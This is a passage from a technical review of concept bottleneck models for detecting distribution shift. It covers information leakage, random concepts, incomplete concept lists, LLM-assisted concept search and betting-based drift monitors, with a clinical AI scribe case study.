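*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces these results to the training objective. The concept loss requires the model's representation of a concept to contain enough information to predict that concept, but it doesn't penalize additional information. In principle, the representation could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

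One experiment used the 3dshapes images of an object in a room. The concepts described the object's color and size, and the outcome was its shape. A jointly trained CBM predicted the concepts perfectly and identified the shape in 100 percent of the images. Two versions that passed only yes-or-no concept values to the outcome predictor identified the shape in 29.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four shapes. Almost all of the jointly trained model's information about shape therefore came from what its scores carried beyond the concepts.

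To measure leakage, they trained one classifier to predict an unlisted property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the CBM's representation. The *uncertainty reduction ratio* is the drop in uncertainty from adding the representation, as a share of the property's total uncertainty. The ratio was 18.1 percent for the colors of the floor and wall, and 20.6 percent for the viewing angle, which was irrelevant to the outcome. Leakage of properties irrelevant to the outcome is a particular problem for a shift test, because it can't be detected from the CBM's outcome predictions.

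The ratio was much lower on photographs of birds (3.8 percent) and other animals (1.4 percent), about the same as for ordinary networks without concepts. This is only weak evidence that those scores leak little. If the labels describe a species rather than an individual, the true concepts may almost identify the species, and therefore its unlisted properties, leaving little uncertainty for the scores to reduce.

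### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

A large set of scores can preserve nearly the whole embedding even if no score means anything. Suppose the embeddings vary in only two directions, with coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$, and an analyst invents two scores by choosing weights at random:

$$s_1 = 2z_1 + z_2, \qquad s_2 = z_1 - z_2$$

These equations have a unique solution, $z_1 = (s_1+s_2)/3$ and $z_2 = (s_1-2s_2)/3$. Any outcome predictor that works on the embedding can therefore work equally well on the scores if it first computes $z_1$ and $z_2$ from them.

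Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, if the embeddings lie in a subspace with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random projections are almost certain to determine them exactly, however many coordinates the embeddings have. Real embeddings may lie near a curved surface instead. A version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that enough random projections approximately preserve all the distances between points on the surface. The required number grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates.

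They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using embeddings from CLIP. They drew the weights of the concept predictor at random, froze them and trained only a linear outcome predictor. As they added random scores, accuracy approached that of a classifier using the full embedding. CBMs with named concepts from three common sources did only slightly better than CBMs with the same number of random scores. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, the bird photographs and the synthetic Elements images.

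Task accuracy therefore does not show that a score measures the concept it is named after. A significant result in a shift test does not show this either, because the random scores would also give significant results when the embeddings shift. Suppose the embeddings vary equally in 20 directions, and the target mean differs from the source mean by 0.4 standard deviations along one of them. With 10,000 inputs per domain, more than half of 112 random scores would show a significant change after a Bonferroni correction. If these scores were labeled with the names of the 112 bird attributes, the analyst would get a long list of convincing but meaningless findings.

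For a more informative check, Park shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then contain no information about the images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing (10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10). The label-free CBM leaked strongly in this test because its outcome predictor could predict the class from the continuous scores. Park's own model showed no sign of leakage. But the check can detect only leakage that helps predict the outcome, so it could miss leaked information about the camera.

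Accurate concept predictions can still leak information, so an analyst has to check fidelity and leakage separately. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the concept predictor on images from the task itself, it made no errors, yet the trained outcome predictor used more leaked information than it did with any of the less accurate concept predictors.

### Leakage when the inputs change

Leaked information can change between domains even when the concepts do not. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of concept models on clean images and tested them on images with added noise. They then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, as an expert might. In an ordinary CBM, this replaces each score with a constant. After they corrected every concept, accuracy was the same on clean and noisy images.

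Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score, which lets them pass on information that the concept list lacks. On bird photographs with a quarter of the usual concepts, they reached 74.4 percent accuracy without noise, compared with 56.5 percent for an ordinary CBM. But on noisy images, their accuracy remained well below its normal level even after the researchers corrected every concept. The vectors for clean and noisy images still formed separate groups, because the correction did not remove the leaked information. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*. A two-sample test on such vectors could find a shift between two sets of images whose concepts are identical.

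Noise can affect single scores, and it also made the concept predictions less certain. Suppose a concept occurs in 20 percent of the images in both domains, and noise lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 for images with the concept and raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 for images without it. The average score rises from 0.26 to 0.38, although no label changes at a threshold of 0.5.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model that reduces the leaked part of a concept's vector when the concept's score is close to 0.5. With noise in 5 percent of the pixels, it classified 29.7 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 24.1 percent for a concept embedding model. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs making the model uncertain. In the camera example, outdoor photographs from camera B score 0.9 instead of 0.8, so the model would be more confident about them and keep more of the leaked information.

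### What the remedies cost

It is reasonable to accept some leakage in a model that makes predictions, but not in a shift test. A shift test gains nothing from better outcome predictions, and it reports leaked information as if it belonged to the named concept. For prediction models, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often predict poorly. In this view, some leakage is benign if the model still responds correctly when an expert changes a concept.

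The simplest remedy is to test labels instead of scores, but using labels clearly reduces prediction accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared four CBMs on the bird photographs, using either scores or labels and either joint or independent training. All four had a concept accuracy of 95.6 percent. The jointly trained model with scores identified the species correctly 70.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 to 65.0 percent for the other three.

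A shift test does not have that drawback, though it can miss real changes that don't cross the threshold, such as the earlier rise in calibrated scores from 0.3 to 0.4. Leakage can also affect the labels when many scores lie near the threshold. Suppose a tenth of the photographs in each domain show covered terraces, which count as indoor but score 0.45 with camera A and 0.55 with camera B. As camera B's share rises from 10 to 70 percent, the share of photographs labeled "outdoor" rises by 6 points, because the leakage makes error rates differ between the domains.

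A set of labels can carry more than any one of them. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random planes through the space of pixel values and labeled each image by the side it fell on. They then predicted whether the digit was odd or even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true labels | Accuracy from predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
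| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The labels were correct, but together they showed roughly where an image lay relative to the others. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that yes-or-no concepts can leak information when they are irrelevant to the task.

Small errors can add up in the same way. Suppose 20 concepts each occur in 20 percent of the photographs, and the predictor's rate of "yes" labels for each concept is 3 percentage points higher on photographs from camera B. When camera B becomes more common, each predicted frequency rises by only 1.8 points. With 1,000 photographs per domain, a test of one concept at the 0.05 level would detect this rise about 17 percent of the time. If the labels are independent, a joint test of all 20 would detect it about 78 percent of the time and wrongly suggest that the photographs' contents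 had changed.

Independent training protects shift tests from leakage less well than it protects prediction. Margeloiu and colleagues recommend it because an outcome predictor trained only on true concept values cannot learn to use leaked information. But a shift test works directly on the concept scores, and the digits experiment shows that these can contain leaked information even without joint training.

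A third approach limits the excess information during training. The *minimal CBM* of Almudévar and colleagues adds a penalty that pulls the representation of each concept toward one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. The following uncertainty reduction ratios are for unlisted properties that could help predict the outcome:

| Images | Ordinary CBM | Minimal CBM with the strongest penalty |
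|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D (a robot arm with objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Other animals | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The penalty removed the measured leakage from the simple images but barely reduced it on CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy on the birds fell only from 96.3 to 95.8 percent. Task accuracy fell much more on 3dshapes, from 100 to 30.1 percent, because the concepts alone contain little information about shape. This loss would not matter for a shift test. A more serious limitation is that the penalty works only on variation in the training data. If every training photograph came from camera A, the penalty would not train the model to ignore the effects of camera B.

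Galliamov and colleagues instead penalize all the information that the concept scores contain about the input. This total has two parts:

$$I(s;x) = I(s;c) + I(s;x \mid c)$$

The first part is information about the concept itself, which the test needs, and only the second is leakage. The concept loss has to keep the penalty from removing the first part. On the bird data, the penalty raised concept accuracy from 95.6 to about 96 percent for the jointly trained model that uses scores. On the data for other animals, it lowered concept accuracy from 97.9 to as low as 96.6 percent for the independently trained model that uses labels.

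An analyst can also check for harmful leakage directly by comparing the scores of inputs that have the same true label. In the camera example, the average score among outdoor photographs rises from 0.81 to 0.87. If people identify 50 outdoor photographs at random in each domain, the difference has a standard error of about 0.008, so the analyst would almost certainly detect the rise. But a difference could also mean that the outdoor scenes have become easier to recognize. To investigate the cause, the analyst can compare the domains separately for each camera if the files record which camera took each photograph. In this example, the apparent rise in outdoor photographs then disappears.

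## When the changed property is not on the list

In the camera example, leakage made an unlisted change look like an increase in outdoor photographs. If the scores had contained no information about the camera, they would have shown no change, and the analyst might have concluded that the two sets of photographs were alike.

### Different embeddings, identical concepts

A fixed concept predictor $g$ computes the scores from the embedding, $s = g(z)$. For any set $B$ of possible scores, let $g^{-1}(B)$ be the set of embeddings whose scores fall in $B$. In either domain $d$,

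$$P_d(s \in B) = P_d\big(z \in g^{-1}(B)\big)$$

If the embeddings have the same distribution in both domains, so do the concept scores, because the scores are computed from the embeddings. The reverse is not true, because different embeddings can have the same scores.

Take the earlier predictors for politics and religion, with weights of (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.0, −1.0). Suppose every target embedding moves by (0, 0.2, 0.4). The politics logit changes by −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 and the religion logit by 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, but the anger logit, with weights of (−0.5, −1.0, 1.5), rises by 0.4. An analyst who tests only politics and religion therefore cannot detect this shift, however large the sample, unless anger is added to the list. With 20 linear predictors and 768 coordinates, there are at least 748 independent directions in which the embeddings can move without affecting any logit.

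The implication concerns the true distributions, not test results. A concept test can reject when MMD on the embeddings does not, because it compares fewer variables and may have more power. The implication also doesn't cover labels that a language model produces directly from the comments.

### How an omission changes the diagnosis

A missing concept can also lead to the wrong explanation of a real loss of accuracy. Suppose the toxicity classifier is wrong on 10 percent of sincere comments and 40 percent of sarcastic ones, in both domains. Sarcasm is independent of all the named concepts, and the share of sarcastic comments rises from 20 to 60 percent between domains. The overall error rate then rises from 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 percent to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 percent. This is purely a covariate shift, because the error rate on each kind of comment stays the same.

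Now suppose the list omits sarcasm. Let $q_d(c)$ be the share of sarcastic comments among those with named concepts $c$ in domain $d$. The average error on these comments is

$$Z_d(c) = 0.10\,\big(1 - q_d(c)\big) + 0.40\,q_d(c)$$

so the change in error for fixed named concepts is

$$Z_1(c) - Z_0(c) = 0.30\,\big(q_1(c) - q_0(c)\big) = 0.30 \times (0.60 - 0.20) = 0.12$$

This is the outcome part of the loss, and it accounts for all 12 points. The covariate part is zero because $Z_0(c)$ is 16 percent for every combination of named concepts, so changing the mix of combinations does not change its average. A test that uses only the named concepts therefore reports a pure outcome shift, and more data strengthens that result.

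A listed concept that often accompanies sarcasm helps only a little. Suppose exclamation marks appear in 70 percent of sarcastic comments and 20 percent of sincere ones.

| Variables in the test | Covariate part | Outcome part |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts and sarcasm | 12.0 points | 0 points |
| Named concepts and exclamation marks | 2.3 points | 9.7 points |
| Named concepts only | 0 points | 12.0 points |

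All three rows are correct for the variables they use, but it would be a mistake to read the last one as evidence that raters have changed their standards. There are two ways to combine SHIFT with concepts, and only the one that keeps the embedding for the aggregate test can avoid this mistake, provided the embedding represents sarcasm.

### Choosing a repair

The source labels in this example are still right, but an analyst who thinks the raters' standards have changed will treat them as out of date and pay for new ones. The analyst could instead retrain the classifier on the source data, giving each sarcastic comment a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3 and each sincere one a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. Labeling target comments would also help, because many of them would be sarcastic, but it would cost more. Reweighting by the named concepts would do nothing if their frequencies haven't changed, because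 every weight would be 1.

One way to check the diagnosis is to have the current raters relabel a random sample of source comments. If they agree with the old labels about as often as the original raters agreed with each other, a change in standards is an unlikely cause.

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study the general problem. They consider hospitals whose patients belong to the same unrecorded subgroups in different proportions. Within each subgroup, nothing differs between the hospitals. If $u$ is the subgroup, the right prediction in the target is

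$$P_1(y \mid x) \propto \sum_u P_0(y \mid x, u)\,P_0(u \mid x)\,\frac{P_1(u)}{P_0(u)}$$

Suppose a comment with a given wording is equally likely to be sarcastic or sincere in the source. Raters call it toxic 80 percent of the time if it is sarcastic and 20 percent if it is sincere, so its probability of being toxic is 50 percent. With the weights of 3 and 0.5, the chance that it is sarcastic rises to 86 percent in the target, and its probability of being toxic rises to 71 percent. The prediction for the same wording should therefore change, even though raters still judge sarcastic and sincere comments as they did before.

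Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the analyst can sometimes make this correction without observing the subgroup. The source data must include concepts that link the inputs to the outcome within each subgroup, and a noisy proxy for the subgroup, such as a patient's region for income. The target data can be unlabeled. But the method assumes that only the subgroups' frequencies have changed, so it cannot show whether raters have changed as well.

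### Measuring whether a list is complete

The standard measure of coverage comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. *Completeness* is the share of a model's accuracy, above guessing, that the concept scores can recover:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concept scores} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

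If a model with ten classes is right 90 percent of the time, and the best prediction from its concepts is right 70 percent of the time, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75. Yeh and colleagues find the best prediction by training a small network that maps the concept scores back into the original model's embedding space.

Leaving out a single concept can reduce completeness to zero. In one example, each concept is an independent fair coin flip, and the outcome depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. Knowing all but one of the flips doesn't help predict the outcome.

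A concept list can have high completeness and still omit properties that might shift. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the concept list for a set of animal photographs from 85 properties to nine. A linear classifier given the true values of these nine still chose the correct animal from 50 classes 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for an ordinary network. By the formula above, the nine properties have a completeness of at least 0.82, yet the analyst can no longer test the other 76 by name.

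A list can also be complete without including properties that do not affect the outcome. The 112 bird attributes identify the species perfectly, but they describe the bird, so they would not show that more of the target photographs were taken over water. A list can also look almost complete when it omits a property that is rare in the source. If only 1 percent of source comments were sarcastic, sarcasm would add 0.3 points to the classifier's error on the source, so a list without it would look almost complete for predicting errors, even though sarcasm could become common in the target.

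A list can also suit one domain better than another. In the brain-injury study by Feng and colleagues, one of the two hospital campuses supplied three quarters of the patients. The model's AUC was 0.93 at that campus and 0.71 at the other, where the most important concept, loss of consciousness, did not distinguish patients well. When the researchers gave the campuses equal weight and searched for concepts again, the AUC stayed at 0.93 at the larger campus and rose to 0.80 at the smaller one.

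For shift tests, how well the concepts reconstruct the embedding is a better guide to coverage. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that accurate reconstruction also limits the loss in prediction. If a decoder can rebuild the embedding from the concepts with a root-mean-square error of $e$, and the outcome predictor never magnifies a difference between embeddings by more than a factor of $L$, the concepts can reproduce the predictor's outputs with an error of at most $Le$. If reconstruction is exact in both domains, the concepts determine the embedding, so any shift in the embedding must also change the concepts.

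However, the error $e$ is an average over one distribution, so it can be much larger on another. Suppose reconstruction is off by 10 units on one source input in a thousand and exact on the rest. The root-mean-square error is then 0.3, but it rises to 5.5 if such inputs make up 30 percent of the target. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the concept scores measure what their names describe, since enough random scores can determine an embedding too.

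Tapli and colleagues propose a way to assess a concept list before training a CBM. They convert each image's similarities to the concepts into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if only a few concepts fit the image well. This can identify a list of irrelevant concepts, but not whether a relevant concept is missing. The highest possible entropy for $K$ concepts is $\log K$, so removing concepts can improve a list's score even when the list then covers less.

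### How a missing concept affects the listed ones

An unlisted property can make predictions less accurate without becoming more common. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the highest accuracy achievable from the listed concepts when all properties follow a joint normal distribution. In a simple case, the outcome is positive when the sum of a listed property with variance 1 and an unlisted property with variance 1.25 is positive. Predictions from the listed property alone are right 81 percent of the time if the covariance between the two properties is 0.5, but 65 percent of the time if it is −0.5. A shift in covariance from 0.5 to −0.5 would therefore lower accuracy by 16 points without changing either property's own distribution.

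The paper is mainly about unlisted concepts that contradict the relations people expect between listed ones. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat expects that moving toward one pole means moving away from the other. A traveler who descends below the surface gets closer to both, which makes no sense until depth is added to the list. In simulations, omitting such a concept lowered a CBM's accuracy and worsened its predictions of the listed concepts. A gap in coverage can therefore reduce fidelity, at least in the jointly trained CBMs studied.

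Parisini and colleagues also propose a measure for detecting these contradictions. They compare the directions of the listed concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding as a large set of features, most of them inactive. Directions that affect the prediction more get more weight. They tested the measure on a sarcasm detection task with 28,000 news headlines, where the listed concepts were positive and negative sentiment. The measure was higher when the list omitted sentiment intensity than when the list included it. A comparison of gulls and terns gave a similar result.

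The evidence is still limited. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, and it came from ten cross-validation folds that share most of their training data. The researchers also knew which concept was missing, while an analyst would have to infer it from a high score. The measure uses one dataset at a time, so it can indicate that a list is inadequate but cannot detect a shift.

### A residual check

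A more direct check for unlisted changes is to ask whether the embedding still helps tell the domains apart once the concepts are known. If the concepts account for the whole shift, inputs with the same concepts have the same distribution of embeddings in both domains:

$$p_0(z \mid c) = p_1(z \mid c)$$

With a short list of yes-or-no concept labels, the analyst can train one domain classifier on the labels alone and another on the labels and the embedding, then compare them on held-out data. In the sarcasm example, if the named concepts haven't changed, the first classifier can do no better than chance. If the embedding represents sarcasm clearly, the second can assign sarcastic comments to the target and sincere ones to the source, and be right (60 + 80)/2 = 70 percent of the time. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the domain labels only among comments with identical concept labels.

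With many concepts or continuous scores, few inputs match exactly. Lee and colleagues show how to convert any conditional independence test into a test of this hypothesis. Their method sets aside a small part of the data so that the number of inputs from each domain varies randomly, as independence tests assume.

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, offer a method based on MMD. It lets an analyst specify a "context" that may change without raising an alarm, such as the time of day. For the residual check, the context is the vector of concepts. The procedure has three steps:

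1. For a held-out part of the target, compare source and target embeddings whose contexts are similar to each held-out context, and average the differences.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that an input with a given context comes from the target.
3. Draw new domain labels at random using these probabilities, recompute the average difference, and repeat. The p-value is the share of repetitions that give a larger difference than the real labels.

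The second step preserves the known change in the concepts. In the earlier example with 100 political comments in the source and 150 in the target, each political comment gets a target label with probability 150/250 = 0.60, and each other comment with probability 350/750 = 0.47. Ordinary shuffling would use 0.50 for both, and the test could then count the change in the share of political comments as unexplained. As in SHIFT, every context in the target must also occur in the source.

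In an ImageNet experiment, Cobb and Van Looveren used a model's predicted probabilities for six broad classes as the context. Their method kept its false-alarm rate under control when the mix of classes changed. When the images within only one or two classes changed, it detected the change more often than ordinary MMD. Matching on a list of 100 concepts would be much harder than matching on six probabilities.

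The check can reject even when the changed property is on the list. As in the earlier conditional test of anger, if the predictor misses some political comments, more of them will be labeled non-political when politics becomes more common, and the check may detect this in the embedding. Harmless differences, such as larger yellow bills, can also cause a rejection. With enough data, the check will reject for almost any real list, so the size of the unexplained part matters more than the p-value.

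Mutual information provides a measure of that size. Because the predictor computes the concepts from the embedding, the information about the domain splits exactly:

$$I(d; z) = I(d; c) + I(d; z \mid c)$$

Suppose political comments rise from 20 to 30 percent of the total and sarcastic comments rise from 20 to 60 percent, independently, and the embedding represents these two changes and no others. If only politics is on the list, the concepts provide 0.010 of the 0.133 bits that distinguish the domains. With 500 comments per domain, the rise in politics would be highly statistically significant but would account for only 7 percent of the difference.

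### Residual channels

Some CBMs carry unlisted information in a *residual channel*, a set of unnamed variables that the outcome predictor uses along with the concepts. On the animal photographs with nine concepts, a CBM restricted to yes-or-no concepts was 68.2 percent accurate, and Marcou and colleagues reached 91.8 percent by adding 20 residual variables. On the bird photographs with 22 concepts, accuracy rose from 47.9 to 68.2 percent. *Inherently interpretable* language models also need such a channel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that divides its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Removing the residual lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, from 0.36 to about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

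Residual variables could correct the diagnosis in a shift test even though they have no names. If one of them measured sarcasm, the split would again attribute all 12 points to a covariate shift. The analyst would know that something unlisted had become more common and could read the comments with high values of that variable to find out what. Twenty residual variables also require far fewer tests than 768 coordinates. But residual variables trained to predict toxicity will capture sarcasm only if it helps predict toxicity. Training them to predict the classifier's errors would make more sense when looking for causes of harm.

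A shift in a residual variable does not prove that the list is incomplete, because the channel may repeat information that the concepts already contain. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how often a model's prediction stays the same when the channel no longer depends on the input. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts identified the digits, which was enough to compute the sum. Penalizing changed predictions largely solved the problem for models whose outcome predictor was flexible enough to add the digits.

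Marcou and colleagues let the residual variables depend on the concepts, so that correcting a concept also updates the related residuals. When they used 500 residual variables without training the model to respond to corrections, correcting the concepts hardly affected its accuracy. In a shift test, a rise in a named concept can also change the residuals that depend on it. The analyst should therefore test the residuals among inputs with the same concepts, as in the residual check.

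### Searching for the missing concept

A language model can help turn an unexplained difference into a named concept. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* presents a search method called BC-LLM, which starts with a short list of yes/no questions and repeatedly tries to replace one of them:

1. Before the search, the language model describes every input in short phrases.
2. The method removes one concept from the list and randomly chooses part of the data, such as half.
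3. In this part, it finds the phrases that best predict the outcome beyond what the remaining concepts already explain.
4. The language model reads these phrases and proposes several new questions, then answers them for every input.
5. The method uses the rest of the data to decide whether a new question should replace the old one.

With a single proposal, the probability of accepting it is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_{\text{rest}} \mid y_{\text{part}}, \text{new list})}{p(y_{\text{rest}} \mid y_{\text{part}}, \text{old list})}\right\}$$

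A new question always replaces the old one if it makes the remaining outcomes more probable. If it makes them four times less probable, it still replaces the old one a quarter of the time, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. The share of visited lists that contain a concept indicates how strongly the data support it.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the search converges to the best lists as the sample grows, even if the language model's initial guesses are poor. The model must still be able to propose the right question. For 1,000 comments, searching for five concepts over five rounds takes about 25,000 calls, because each call can answer several questions. The earlier list of 674 questions takes 674,000 calls.

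In one experiment, the researchers gave BC-LLM photographs from 37 families of birds without revealing that the task was to identify species. Its average accuracy was 68.0 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for CBMs using human annotations and 66.4 percent for an ordinary image network, though the confidence intervals overlap. In another experiment, they simulated an outcome from five facts in clinical notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts. When they used BC-LLM to add concepts from notes to a hospital's readmission model, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The added concepts included substance dependence, which the hospital's tabular data rarely recorded.

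An analyst could adapt the search to shifts by having it predict which domain an input came from. If the existing concepts stayed on the list, the search would look for differences between the domains that those concepts don't explain. Having it predict the classifier's errors would find properties that make inputs hard to classify. Both searches should find sarcasm. But the published experiments all predicted ordinary outcomes, so they don't show how well the method finds changed properties.

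The search can also miss the right concept because the instructions exclude it. Feng and colleagues used a related search to predict kidney injury after surgery. Their first instructions mentioned only patient characteristics, and the resulting model had an AUC of 0.60. An anesthesiologist and the rest of the team noticed that the agent had not considered the type of surgery, an omission that more rounds of the same search might never have corrected. After they revised the instructions to include surgical risks and gave examples, the AUC rose to 0.70.

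### Longer lists and fresh data

The simplest remedy is a longer list, but each added concept makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter. The table below gives power calculations for one property that rises from 20 to 30 percent. Its second column gives made-up chances that the list includes this property, which grow with the list's length.

| Concepts on the list | Chance that the list includes the property | Chance of detecting it if listed, 500 inputs per domain | Overall chance, 500 per domain | Overall chance, 2,000 per domain |
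|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 74% | 22% | 30% |
| 200 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 29% | 23% | 80% |
| 13,914 | 90% | 16% | 15% | 90% |

With 500 inputs per domain, the list of 200 does best. With 2,000, the penalty for extra tests almost disappears and the longest list does best. The best length therefore depends on the sample size and on how small a change the analyst wants to detect.

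Longer lists also contain more overlapping concepts. In the clinical notes, BC-LLM found many versions of the smoking question that the data could not distinguish. Each version may appear in only a small share of the visited lists, even if nearly every list includes some question about smoking. The analyst should add up the support for these versions and merge them before running a conditional test.

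The final test after a search also needs fresh data, just as SHIFT tests a subgroup on data not used to choose it. BC-LLM splits the data itself, but it draws a new split at every step, so all of the data influence the final list. The analyst therefore has to set aside a separate sample from each domain before the search begins.

Setting data aside can be worthwhile despite the smaller sample. Suppose the analyst has 500 comments per domain and uses half for the search. If the search returns only the property that rose from 20 to 30 percent, one test on the other half detects the rise 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for testing 200 concepts on all the data. If the search returns five concepts, each is tested at a threshold of 0.01, which removes the advantage.

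## Concepts, raw dimensions and sparse autoencoder features compared

When inputs arrive one at a time, an analyst can use each new input to test a guess based on the earlier ones and then to improve the next guess, without setting data aside for a final test. Zhou and colleagues built a monitor on this idea and ran it on the same data streams with three kinds of variables: raw embeddings, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and concepts proposed by a language model.

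### Testing by betting

The monitor bets that the data have changed. Before each input arrives, it uses the past inputs to choose a *witness function* $f_t$, which should give higher values after the change than before it. When input $x_t$ arrives, the monitor compares its value with the average over a *calibration set* $z_1, \dots, z_m$, which the analyst collected before monitoring began:

$$r_t = f_t(x_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(z_i)$$

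The difference $r_t$ is the return on the bet. At every step the monitor adds one new unit of money to its total and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of everything it has:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 300. Zhou and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$.

For example, suppose the witness function is 1 if a restaurant review mentions the ambiance and 0 if it does not, and 52 percent of the calibration reviews mention it. A review that mentions ambiance multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 1.24, and any other review multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.52 × 1.24 + 0.48 × 0.74 = 1, so the bets break even on average. If mentions rise to 88 percent, the average multiplier is 1.18, and a unit staked when the change happens typically grows to 300 after about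 37 reviews. The monitor adds a new unit at every step because the time of the change is not known in advance, and money staked long before it may be mostly gone by then.

If nothing has changed, no witness function can make the bets profitable on average, because the monitor has to choose the function before the input arrives. After $t$ inputs it has put in $t$ units, so its expected total is $t$. An alarm requires a total of at least 300, so the average time to a false alarm must be at least 300 inputs. This is true however the monitor chooses its functions, so it can try one hypothesis after another, or use ones suggested by a language model, without raising more false alarms than the threshold allows. Unlike a single test at a significance level of 0.05, a monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, and the threshold controls only how long that takes on average.

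The argument also requires the exact average of the witness function before the change, which the calibration set can only estimate. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as the calibration set grows, if the set is a random sample of pre-change data and the monitor never uses it to choose a witness function. In simulations, 30 calibration inputs were enough to meet the target time to a false alarm. With 10 inputs, the time fell short only when the target was 10,000.

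These results are averages over many calibration sets, but an analyst has only one. If just 13 of the 30 calibration reviews happened to mention ambiance, a monitor that kept betting on ambiance would slowly gain wealth even though nothing had changed.

### Three kinds of variables on the same streams

Zhou and colleagues created three of their four streams by sampling more inputs with a chosen property after a certain point. Two of these used seabirds from the bird photographs. The fourth stream came from a hospital where an AI "scribe" drafts clinical notes and clinicians correct them. Each input was the set of edits a clinician made to one draft, and the change was an update to the scribe in February 2026. The delay is the average number of inputs from the change to the alarm, or to the end of the stream if there was no alarm.

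| Stream | Change | Inputs before and after | Shortest delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | 50 and 300 | Concepts, then the combination |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 50 and 300 | The combination, then concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 50 and 300 | The combination, then concepts, with the others close behind |
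| Clinical notes | The scribe is updated | 100 and 150 | The combination and embeddings |

The embedding monitor estimated when the average embedding had changed, then trained a logistic regression to tell earlier inputs from later ones and used its output as the witness function. The SAE monitor did the same with 32 learned features. The concept monitor adapted BC-LLM's search for missing concepts. It grouped the language model's phrases into topics, looked for topics that had become more or less common, and had the model turn these into yes/no questions. It bet on at most four of the resulting concepts at a time. The combined monitor averaged the money of the embedding and concept monitors.

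On the reviews, the concept monitor soon selected questions such as whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true difference between the average embeddings before and after the change. On the bird photographs, it usually found the right property too, although for white crowns it sometimes found the opposite, a dark head or crown. These changes suited concepts because a single question could capture each one, and the researchers had chosen properties that people had already named and labeled.

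The update to the scribe changed the drafts in many ways at once. They became shorter and better organized, and clinicians had less to delete. Embeddings detected the change faster than concepts or SAE features did, probably because many coordinates moved together. The concepts were more useful for understanding it. In one stream, the share of drafts judged to contain unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93 to 60 percent. The hospital's AI operations team found the concept monitor easier to act on, and rheumatologists independently reported less unnecessary text. The search favors concepts that seem to have changed, so figures like these probably exaggerate the differences somewhat.

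A change in a concept still needs interpretation. For example, the share of notes in which the clinician corrected or improved diagnostic information rose from 38 to 59 percent. The new drafts may have contained more diagnostic errors, or clinicians who had less to delete may have paid more attention to the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues warn that a concept can be correlated with a change without causing it.

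The combination ranked first or second on every stream, and it adds little delay. If only one monitor's wealth is growing, it has to reach 600 for the average to reach 300, which takes about five more reviews in the ambiance example. Averaging also preserves the false-alarm guarantee, so an analyst who does not know whether the next change will be narrow or broad has good reason to run both monitors.

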